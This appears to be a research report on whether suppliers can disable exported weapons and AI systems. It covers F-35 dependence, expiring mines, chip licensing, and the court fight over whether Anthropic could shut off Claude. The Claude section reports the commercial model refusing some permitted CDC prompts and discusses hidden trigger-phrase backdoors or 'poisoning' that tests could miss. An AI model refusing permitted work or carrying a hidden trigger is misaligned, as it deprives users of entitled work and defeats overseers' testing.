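In March 2025, the Trump administration paused military aid to Ukraine, and newspapers in several European countries raised the possibility that Washington could also switch off exported F-35s. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* collects the first official replies. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March, "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later, the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland did not need anyone's consent to use it in self-defence. Lockheed Martin referred journalists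 to both statements.

The American office that runs the programme was more direct, saying "There is no kill switch" in a statement that Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* dates to 18 March. By then, two allies were openly reconsidering their plans. Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) reports that Canada, which had a contract for 16 aircraft and planned to buy nearly 90, was reviewing whether buying the rest was still in its interest. Portugal, which had not yet chosen a new fighter, was also reconsidering its options.

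These denials aren't equally strong. Vansina said that Belgium had seen no sign of a switch, which a customer can reasonably claim. The Swiss claim that blocking is impossible would be hard for any customer to establish without examining all the software, and the department's statement, as TWZ quotes it, mentions no such examination. The programme office is much better placed to know, but it also has an interest in selling the aircraft.

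There is no public evidence that the F-35 has a hidden kill switch. Installing one would be a considerable risk for the United States, because an enemy who discovered it might use it against American F-35s. TWZ reports that grounding a customer's aircraft through ALIS or ODIN, the F-35's logistics systems, would break contracts and could endanger the rest of the fleet, if it can be done at all.

The denials of March 2025 cover remote control, outside interference and a "kill switch", but an expiring credential needs none of these. None of the statements mentions expiry, so they don't rule out a credential that would ground an F-35 when it expires, though no public document shows that the aircraft has one. An operator can also be unaware of an expiry date, as O2 was for months while running Ericsson's software.

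In February 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, was asked about the Netherlands' dependence on American support. "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," he said on Dutch radio, as TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* reports. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions so that the owner can install other software. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify Tuinman's claim.

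If Tuinman is right, Dutch engineers could remove a software lock or an expiry check. They would still need to write and test their own updates, and jailbreaking would not give them replacement engine parts or information about new enemy radars. The Netherlands now has no other type of fighter to use while they try.

### Mission data and software updates

Before each sortie, ground crews load mission data onto the F-35. The data describes enemy air defences and helps the aircraft identify radars from their signals and plot a route where those radars are least likely to detect it. Much of the F-35's ability to survive comes from combining this data with its stealth.

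American facilities produce the data for most customers. One such centre serves 11 countries, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, according to a US Air Force description quoted by TWZ. Those countries pay all its costs, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman says that Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and that the United States finally refused in 2009, on the assumption that partners would trust it to act in good faith.

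Mission data can become useless even without a formal expiry date. If an enemy moves its missile batteries or changes its radar signals, last year's package becomes less accurate, and the owner may not discover this until an aircraft is in danger. The effect is less like the Ericsson failure than the Secure Boot expiry, after which PCs kept starting but missed new protections. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without updates could still fly but would be "much more likely to be shot down".

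How much an air force loses in a given year depends on which updates it misses. F-35 software has been so late that the American services received no new combat capability from it in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E. The version then in testing had needed at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three, and some functions that worked in earlier versions no longer did. A partner that Washington had cut off from aircraft software that year would have missed little, but missing a year of mission data during a war would be far more serious.

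TWZ describes Israel as the only F-35 operator with a deal to fly outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. Israel still appears in the US Air Force's list of countries that fund the American data centre, and still has to get spare parts from abroad.

Justin Bronk, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, accepts that the dependence is real but doubts that it is Europe's main problem. An air force that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications, reconnaissance and munitions would be in trouble even if it could produce its own mission data. This is a good argument against treating the F-35 as a special case, but it makes the overall dependence look worse, because Washington could withhold several services at once.

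### Spare parts

The case for dependence is strongest for spare parts, because the F-35 fleet runs short of them even when nobody is refusing to supply them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* says that only one in four American F-35s can perform every mission. In fiscal 2021, the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions 66.8% of the time. Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the support system "cannot fully support the F-35 fleet", which they attribute to years of buying aircraft before there was enough capacity to repair them.

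Owners can't easily maintain their aircraft alone. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney keep important technical data to themselves, and export controls require customers to send many electronic units back to approved facilities for repair. TWZ expects that an air force on its own could keep some aircraft flying for a time using its stocks and parts taken from other aircraft. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long.

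During a parts shortage, a supplier could easily disguise a deliberate refusal by putting one customer at the back of the existing queue. Every F-35 operator sees late deliveries, so that customer would need to compare its waiting times with the others' to notice anything unusual.

Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme in 2019 is the clearest evidence that the United States will exclude a partner. The United States removed Turkey mainly because it had bought Russian air defence missiles, and blocked delivery of aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for. The aircraft never entered Turkish service, so the case can't show how quickly a working fleet would decline.

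Greg Bagwell, a former British air force officer, observed in the same debate that the United States also depends on foreign suppliers. The British company BAE Systems earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and only 26% in Britain. Foreign suppliers could in principle hold back goods that American forces need, so a cutoff might hurt both sides, though it would probably hurt a small customer first.

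### Mines that must stop working

Some weapons are designed to stop working after a set time to protect civilians. *Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines and booby-traps, covers mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. These mines are hard to map and find again because nobody places them by hand.

*Amended Protocol II* requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have a self-destruction mechanism, which automatically blows up the mine, and a backup. The backup, self-deactivation, leaves the mine unable to work when an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out. Under the treaty's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

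If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120. If no more mines destroy themselves between those dates, the backup must disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000, so it has to be 99% reliable. The calculation also assumes that the backup works equally well in mines whose first mechanism has failed, which may not be true if the same defect, such as damage on landing, affects both mechanisms.

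These figures are design requirements, and the treaty contains no test results showing whether real mines meet them. States could postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years, and the Dutch Treaty Database records a declaration by Belarus under that provision in March 2004. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the treaty requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

A deactivated mine still contains explosive, so somebody has to remove it. The government that controls the territory is responsible for this, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

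A self-deactivating mine can't detonate in the normal way once its battery is empty, so its expiry doesn't rely on a clock that someone can set back. The maker also has no continuing power over the user, because there is no renewal to refuse. A tank or an aircraft has to last for decades, so its designers would need a renewable credential.

### Zittrain's proposal for exported weapons

The Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, along with American-made vehicles, guns and tanks that the Iraqi army had left behind. The United States later bombed some of this equipment. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, suggested kill switches as another way to deal with such losses in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (Scientific American, 2014).

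Zittrain proposed that a modern tank or missile should have an expiry date and keep working after that date only if it receives a coded renewal signal from a satellite. Renewal would be routine unless someone had stolen the weapon. The Slashdot post *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* (2014), apparently also by Zittrain, suggests that the owning country could sign a code every six months or so, which soldiers might enter by hand. It compares this with proposals for mines that expire.

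A six-month code would have been slow in the case that inspired it. ISIS used captured weapons to take the Mosul Dam about two months after Mosul fell. If the weapons' renewal dates had been spread evenly over six months, only about a third of the codes would have expired by then. A commenter on Schneier's blog, milkshaken, proposed a lock that would engage about once a month, which would have disabled all the weapons in time. But the Iraqi army would then have had to renew every weapon monthly while it was losing the war.

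Zittrain saw expiry as safer than a shutdown command. He told Popular Science, in *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, that a hacker could at most keep a weapon working past its expiry date, not disable one that nobody had stolen. This is too optimistic, because an enemy could disable such a weapon by jamming its renewals or moving its clock forward. Six-month lifetimes and entering renewals by hand would make jamming much less dangerous.

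Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. If the buyer held it, Iraq could have disabled the tanks it lost. If the supplier held it, he said, weapons would become "a service rather than a product". The UN Security Council could also hold it and use it only after a vote, though he expected vetoes to block most attempts.

In the UN version, Zittrain has weapons renew automatically unless the Security Council votes to stop them, so any permanent member can keep them working by veto. The same hardware could instead require the Council to approve each renewal, which would let any permanent member stop them by veto.

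In *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (Johnson and Alluri, 2015), Zittrain insisted that the kill switch he meant was "a perfectly open one" that buyers would know about and accept. He admitted that many buyers would buy from someone else if the supplier held the switch. The Canadian and Portuguese reviews of 2025 give his prediction some support, since both governments hesitated over a weapon whose supplier denied having a switch.

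He also worried that a kill switch might lead governments to export more weapons by making exports seem safer. If captors then learned to bypass it, the result could be worse than having no switch.

Schneier only linked to the essay on his blog, but most of the replies from readers, many of them pseudonymous, were hostile. One objection was that anyone who keeps a weapon long enough can modify it, so the switch would work once, as a surprise. Zittrain had a fair answer in his Popular Science interview, which was that the lock is worthwhile if defeating it takes the captor enough time and effort. Another reader, Gerard van Vooren, thought a lock could work in something as dependent on software as the F-35, but wondered who would buy a weapon that the United States could disarm.

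A reader named john schilling raised the best technical objection, which is that missiles may sit in a bunker for 20 years with their power completely off, so no clock inside them would be running. Vehicles and aircraft that crews use every week are better candidates, and they were also high on Zittrain's list.

Other readers preferred that soldiers destroy equipment before an enemy could take it. This works without codes or satellites, but only if the soldiers have the time and discipline to do it, which the Iraqi troops who fled Mosul did not have.

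### What is secret and what nobody has tested

The fullest public account of F-35 testing is available only because the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group in Washington, requested it under freedom of information law. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) describes the released report as redacted. The report includes the title of a table on the August 2023 offline test but omits the results. It also records that testers examined the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment in a shielded chamber in November 2021 and February 2022, but does not give their findings.

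Officials have made their denials to journalists, whereas the parties in the court dispute over AI models on classified networks spoke under oath. An ally may know more from its contracts and engineers, but it has little reason to tell a potential enemy which functions it would lose and when.

Some of the gaps come from limited testing rather than secrecy. DOT&E planned nine cyber tests of the F-35 programme for fiscal 2025, but testers carried out three, largely because the team had lost staff. They have had only permanently grounded airframes for cyber tests of the aircraft itself. Even officials with full access to the results may not know how an F-35 in service would respond if someone interfered with its software or cut the aircraft off for months.

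## Court evidence on whether an AI supplier can disable a military model

A legal dispute over Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, has produced sworn statements on whether a supplier can switch off a system the military is using. In March 2026, the Pentagon told a federal court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic's executives swore that the company had no means of doing so. The government later dropped the claim but still won one of the two cases that arose from the dispute.

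The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift every restriction on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes as bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Anthropic refused, so President Trump told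 all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic went to court on 9 March.

### The March claim and the sworn reply

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He added that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors (hidden means of access). In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

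Michael also pointed to the company's conduct. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking with a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation.

The Pentagon had a reason to dislike the proposal, because a commander who has to call a company during an operation depends on someone answering and saying yes. But the permission would have been contractual, and Michael named nothing Anthropic did to stop the use its executive had questioned. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

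Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to Ramasamy, once a Claude model is running on a Pentagon system, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what military users type into it.

### How Claude reaches military users

Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no further role in deploying it on military systems. By contrast, the OpenAI models that Cursor used ran on OpenAI's servers.

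A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the new model's security and give it prompts that resemble real work. They compare its answers with human responses and with expected results for the model. The Pentagon can approve the model for operations only after these tests. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, though it responds to requests and feedback.

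The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot access the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour.

The two disputed bans were in a usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted. By January 2026, that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

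A model can still refuse work without anybody switching it off. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the limits were malicious. The episode provides little evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows how a supplier's choices before delivery can later deprive a customer of a function.

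Ramasamy's account comes from a company that expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue if the government's measures stood. But the Pentagon was in a good position to refute it, because it had Claude on its own systems and was auditing the model for malicious or unintended intrusions. The Pentagon produced no contrary evidence, did not claim that the audit had found anything, and relied on Ramasamy's description of the tests in its own argument. His statement is therefore better evidence than the F-35 denials, which no opposing party with access to the aircraft has had a chance to contest in court.

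### The government's retreat and the August ruling

In a second declaration, a week after the first, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. In later filings, the government said that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). The concern was now "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into the next model before handing it over.

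Judge Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which a court may grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to deployed models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

She also found the poisoning argument unpersuasive. The Pentagon tests each model and decides when to deploy a new one, and it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change. Many other defence suppliers could also try to hide an unwanted function in an update.

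A model could be trained to behave differently when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and prompt tests could miss this, much as a clock test could miss the date-triggered code that worried Japanese experts after the Ericsson failure. This is a real technical difficulty, even though the government didn't prove it in court. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the court found no "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

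Judge Lin also held that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and denied it due process under the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that the designation violated the law it relied on, which concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read that law as covering covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms by a supplier. The Pentagon's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department had used Michael's instead.

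Judge Lin doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Three days before the first measures, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national defence and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The judge rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company and buy from another supplier.

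Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the other case, thought she had underrated the Pentagon's problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stresses the uncertainty that arises "when a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". This objection doesn't depend on a backdoor, since officers might hesitate to plan around a tool whose permitted uses are in dispute. But "control" is a strong word for a restriction that Anthropic could neither enforce technically nor monitor. If the Pentagon had broken the restriction, the company could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model.

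### The second designation

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws at once. The California case concerned section 3252 of one title of federal law, and the Washington case concerned section 4713 of another, according to Anthropic's brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
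| First ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Left it in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck it down, 27 August | Upheld it 2–1, 25 September |
| Must the government expect hostile acts? | Yes | No |

Under section 4713, officials normally have to notify a supplier before they exclude it. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* makes an exception for urgent national security interests, and Hegseth used that exception. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

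At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He said the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might announce new red lines. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that AI models are opaque, whoever makes them. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision from the bench, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

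Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Henderson dissented. The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, although the government had by then given up its claim about deployed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited Claude's reported refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved.

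The two laws helped produce opposite results from much the same technical facts. The majority read the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the government didn't have to show bad intent. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that, on this reading, the law covers any supplier whose actions could deny or limit functions the government considers operationally necessary.

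The majority was right that a company's training choices shape a model and that the customer inherits them. It also had some reason to defer to the defense secretary on how much of this risk to accept. Its point about updates is weaker evidence that a supplier can disable a model, because the California record shows that a new Claude model reaches military users only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The reasoning would also apply to every company that trains an AI model for the armed forces, so it does little to explain why Anthropic was more dangerous than its competitors.

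Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes its complaint that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argued that the panel ignored evidence of retaliation and that Hegseth bypassed the company's right to notice and a response. The majority had treated the procedural shortcomings as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

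The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and there appear to be no reports of a decision since.

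### What a supplier without a switch can still withhold

Under either ruling, the Pentagon still depends on Anthropic, because only Anthropic can supply new versions of Claude. A model that does not change will work next year as it does today, but the military may need a better one by then.

The government's behaviour in April shows how quickly the need for a newer model can arise. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The district court cites news reports from that month that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Amodei also talked with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. If Anthropic had refused to supply Mythos, the older models would have kept running, but the agencies would have gone without a capability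 they evidently wanted.

The approval process lets the Pentagon reject a new version it distrusts, so Anthropic cannot force a change, such as a poisoned update, on the military. If the Pentagon rejects a version, it has to keep the old model or change suppliers, because the process cannot make Anthropic produce a better one.

Customers can also depend on a supplier for support, as the CDC's difficulties with the commercial version showed. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition". Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. These demands suggest that the administration expected the transition to go badly without Anthropic. In its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that requiring Claude for six months contradicted barring contractors from using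 it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The threats also show why a government has less to fear from a domestic supplier than from a foreign one. The US government could at least try to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had considered using in February, while the Netherlands has no such power over Lockheed Martin.

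Anthropic's sworn statements do not settle whether the platforms that run Claude could stop working. Anthropic's partners supply these platforms, which may depend on their own credentials. Ramasamy's statement that a deployed model can't degrade on its own is good evidence against an expiry date in the model itself, but it does not cover the software that loads the model or checks who may use it. There is no evidence that the software around Claude Gov has a weakness like the one in the Ericsson switches' health monitor, but the Pentagon would have to ask the platform operators as well as Anthropic to rule one out.

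Contracts also expire, and the Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, was for two years. When such an agreement ends, a fixed model would presumably still answer questions, but the customer might lose the right to use it and to receive support. Contract terms might not restrain a government in a crisis, since a government that controls the machines can ignore a right that the supplier cannot enforce.

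### The order to remove Claude

During the dispute, only the government's own officials are known to have cut off government users from Claude. On 27 February, the day of Trump's announcement, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude "effective immediately", and the agency that runs a shared AI service for the government said it was suspending all Anthropic models. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks to stop all staff from using Anthropic's tools.

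On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September. He also ordered officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The order applied even to units that were satisfied with Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the model had "exquisite capabilities", and Anthropic says that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback.

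The six-month period probably reflects how hard the model would be to replace, since it is a long time to keep software from a company that officials had called an unacceptable threat. An office whose staff use Claude through a website can block it in an afternoon with little more than inconvenience, but a military unit may have built it into other software, which then has to be adapted to a different model and tested again. The new model also needs security checks and approval before use.

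Trade associations described similar work in a brief to the California court. They said that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts, and didn't know which rules applied when a product already contained something Claude had helped to produce. One of Anthropic's partners did switch to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, but the court record doesn't show how long the switch took or whether the new model did the job as well.

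Under questioning in California, the government described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers said the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. They said a contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately forbade it.

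It is unclear how far the Pentagon got in removing Claude from its systems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government later argued in California that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The March injunction had suspended the measures challenged there, while the section 4713 designation remained in force. After the September ruling, the National Law Review advised contractors to treat that designation as an active requirement.

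The removal order was also slow and conspicuous. Administrators throughout the department had to find the software and delete it, and Anthropic had time to ask a judge to intervene, who did so after three weeks. If Claude had needed a new license every month from a server the chief information officer controlled, he could have stopped it across the department within a month by no longer issuing licenses. He could also have stopped it in a single unit and left the others running.

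## AI processors that need a license to run

Nvidia, the American company whose chips run much of the world's AI, already sells software that depends on a monthly license. Claude's users had no such license for the Pentagon's chief information officer to withhold. Some researchers want to build a similar license check into AI chips, and at least one member of Congress plans to require it by law.

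The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can carry out thousands of calculations at once. Companies train and run AI models on large numbers of them in data centers.

### Nvidia's license server

Nvidia's virtual GPU software lets virtual machines, often several at once, use a physical GPU. When a virtual machine starts, it borrows a license over the network from a license server, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. It keeps the license until it shuts down, then returns it to a shared pool.

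A machine that crashes or loses power can't return its license, so the license server keeps the license on loan for seven days before another machine can have it (Nvidia, 2025). Customers can shorten the loan period, which frees licenses sooner but presumably leaves running machines less time to get through a server failure.

A virtual machine that can't reach the server still starts at full capability. It then loses performance in two stages:

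| Time since start without a license | Graphics | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes | Normal | Normal |
| 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working |

CUDA is Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its GPUs, and most AI software written for those GPUs needs it. An unlicensed machine loses CUDA after a day, so it can no longer run most of that software, even though its screen still updates. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* confirms that the limits disappear once the machine gets a license.

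Customers can use a license server in Nvidia's cloud or run their own, so a site with no internet connection can handle all license checks on its own network. Nvidia can't refuse a license to an individual machine at such a site, but it supplies the customer's pool of licenses and could decline to provide more when the existing ones run out.

The system protects Nvidia's revenue, but its enforcement is inconsistent. For some uses, Nvidia relies on the customer's contract alone, and its status tool lists the product as licensed even when no license has been checked out. The license covers only particular software and graphics functions, so it doesn't give Nvidia general control over the GPUs it has sold.

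### Petrie's design for a chip license

Offline licensing would put the license check in the chip's firmware, so the chip could do no work without a license. James Petrie worked out the simplest version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), and he credits the idea to earlier reports by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and its Commerce Department had asked for technical ways to enforce the rules.

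In Petrie's design, a regulator writes a small file containing one chip's ID number, a license number and the number of clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's work) the license allows. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's owner loads it onto the chip.

When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The firmware then looks for a license and checks that it is for this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has already used, that its allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. These checks need no network connection because the regulator's public key is built into the firmware.

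If no license passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing. If one passes, the chip records the license number to prevent reuse and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. An owner can store several in advance to avoid interruptions.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. If a chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, that lasts

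10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

The chip's memory may not allow licenses this short. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in fuses, bits that a chip can change only once, so that an owner can't erase the record. He guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each license uses one fuse, a chip with 100 to spare needs licenses that last at least 18 days on average to run continuously for five years. A chip with 30 needs licenses that last at least 61 days on average, so a regulator that stopped issuing them might wait two months for a busy chip to stop.

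The license runs out with use rather than on a date, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock and nobody can extend the license by setting a clock back. This would also suit missiles and other equipment that may sit unpowered for years, a problem one reader raised with Zittrain's expiry dates.

The drawback is that a regulator that refuses a chip a new license knows how much more computing the chip can do but, unlike the issuer of a credential with an end date, doesn't know when it will stop. In Petrie's version, switching off the chip forfeits the rest of the current license, but unused licenses remain valid for years. He therefore suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones.

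### What the design assumes about tampering

Petrie ranks firmware verification, rollback protection and memory that an owner can't easily alter as essential. Rollback protection makes a chip reject older firmware even if the manufacturer signed it, so it would block the kind of repair that SoftBank used in 2018.

Petrie concluded from public documentation that Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, already had all of these, though he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. He considered other features useful but less important, such as extra meters to cross-check the count and seals that show whether someone has opened the chip.

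Firmware alone can't protect a chip from an owner with a well-equipped laboratory. Petrie accepts this, but argues that physical tampering might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a reasonable defence against someone training a leading AI model, which takes thousands of chips, but a poor one for a weapon that contains one or two, because a government could spend months on each.

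Owners of existing chips would have to install new firmware to add offline licensing. Petrie suggests that governments could order them to install it, or that continued warranty cover and easier export approval could depend on it. Smugglers would ignore such orders and incentives, so offline licensing would mainly restrict chips that had it when they left the factory.

Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months, deploy the firmware within a year, and follow with a more secure hardware version in two to four years. He thought it was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021, because the chip wouldn't have to tell one kind of work from another.

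More than two years later, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an AI chip that stops working when such a license runs out. This doesn't show that the design is unworkable, since outside researchers can't easily test it on chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and no law gives manufacturers a reason to test it.

### Flexible guarantees and location checks

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader design. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the work. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor whether the AI chip's use followed agreed rules. One rule could be that the chip runs only with a current license, so the design could also enforce offline licensing. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering, which is the main physical weakness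 of offline licensing.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare ways to build such guarantees, from new chips to retrofitted hardware to firmware changes alone. One option repurposes the network controller, which connects a chip to others. A check there could presumably stop chips from joining a large training cluster while leaving each usable on its own. The third part of the work covers treaties under which rival governments might use such hardware to verify each other's promises about AI development.

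The tests since then have been of ways to locate chips, not to stop them. In one method, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips.

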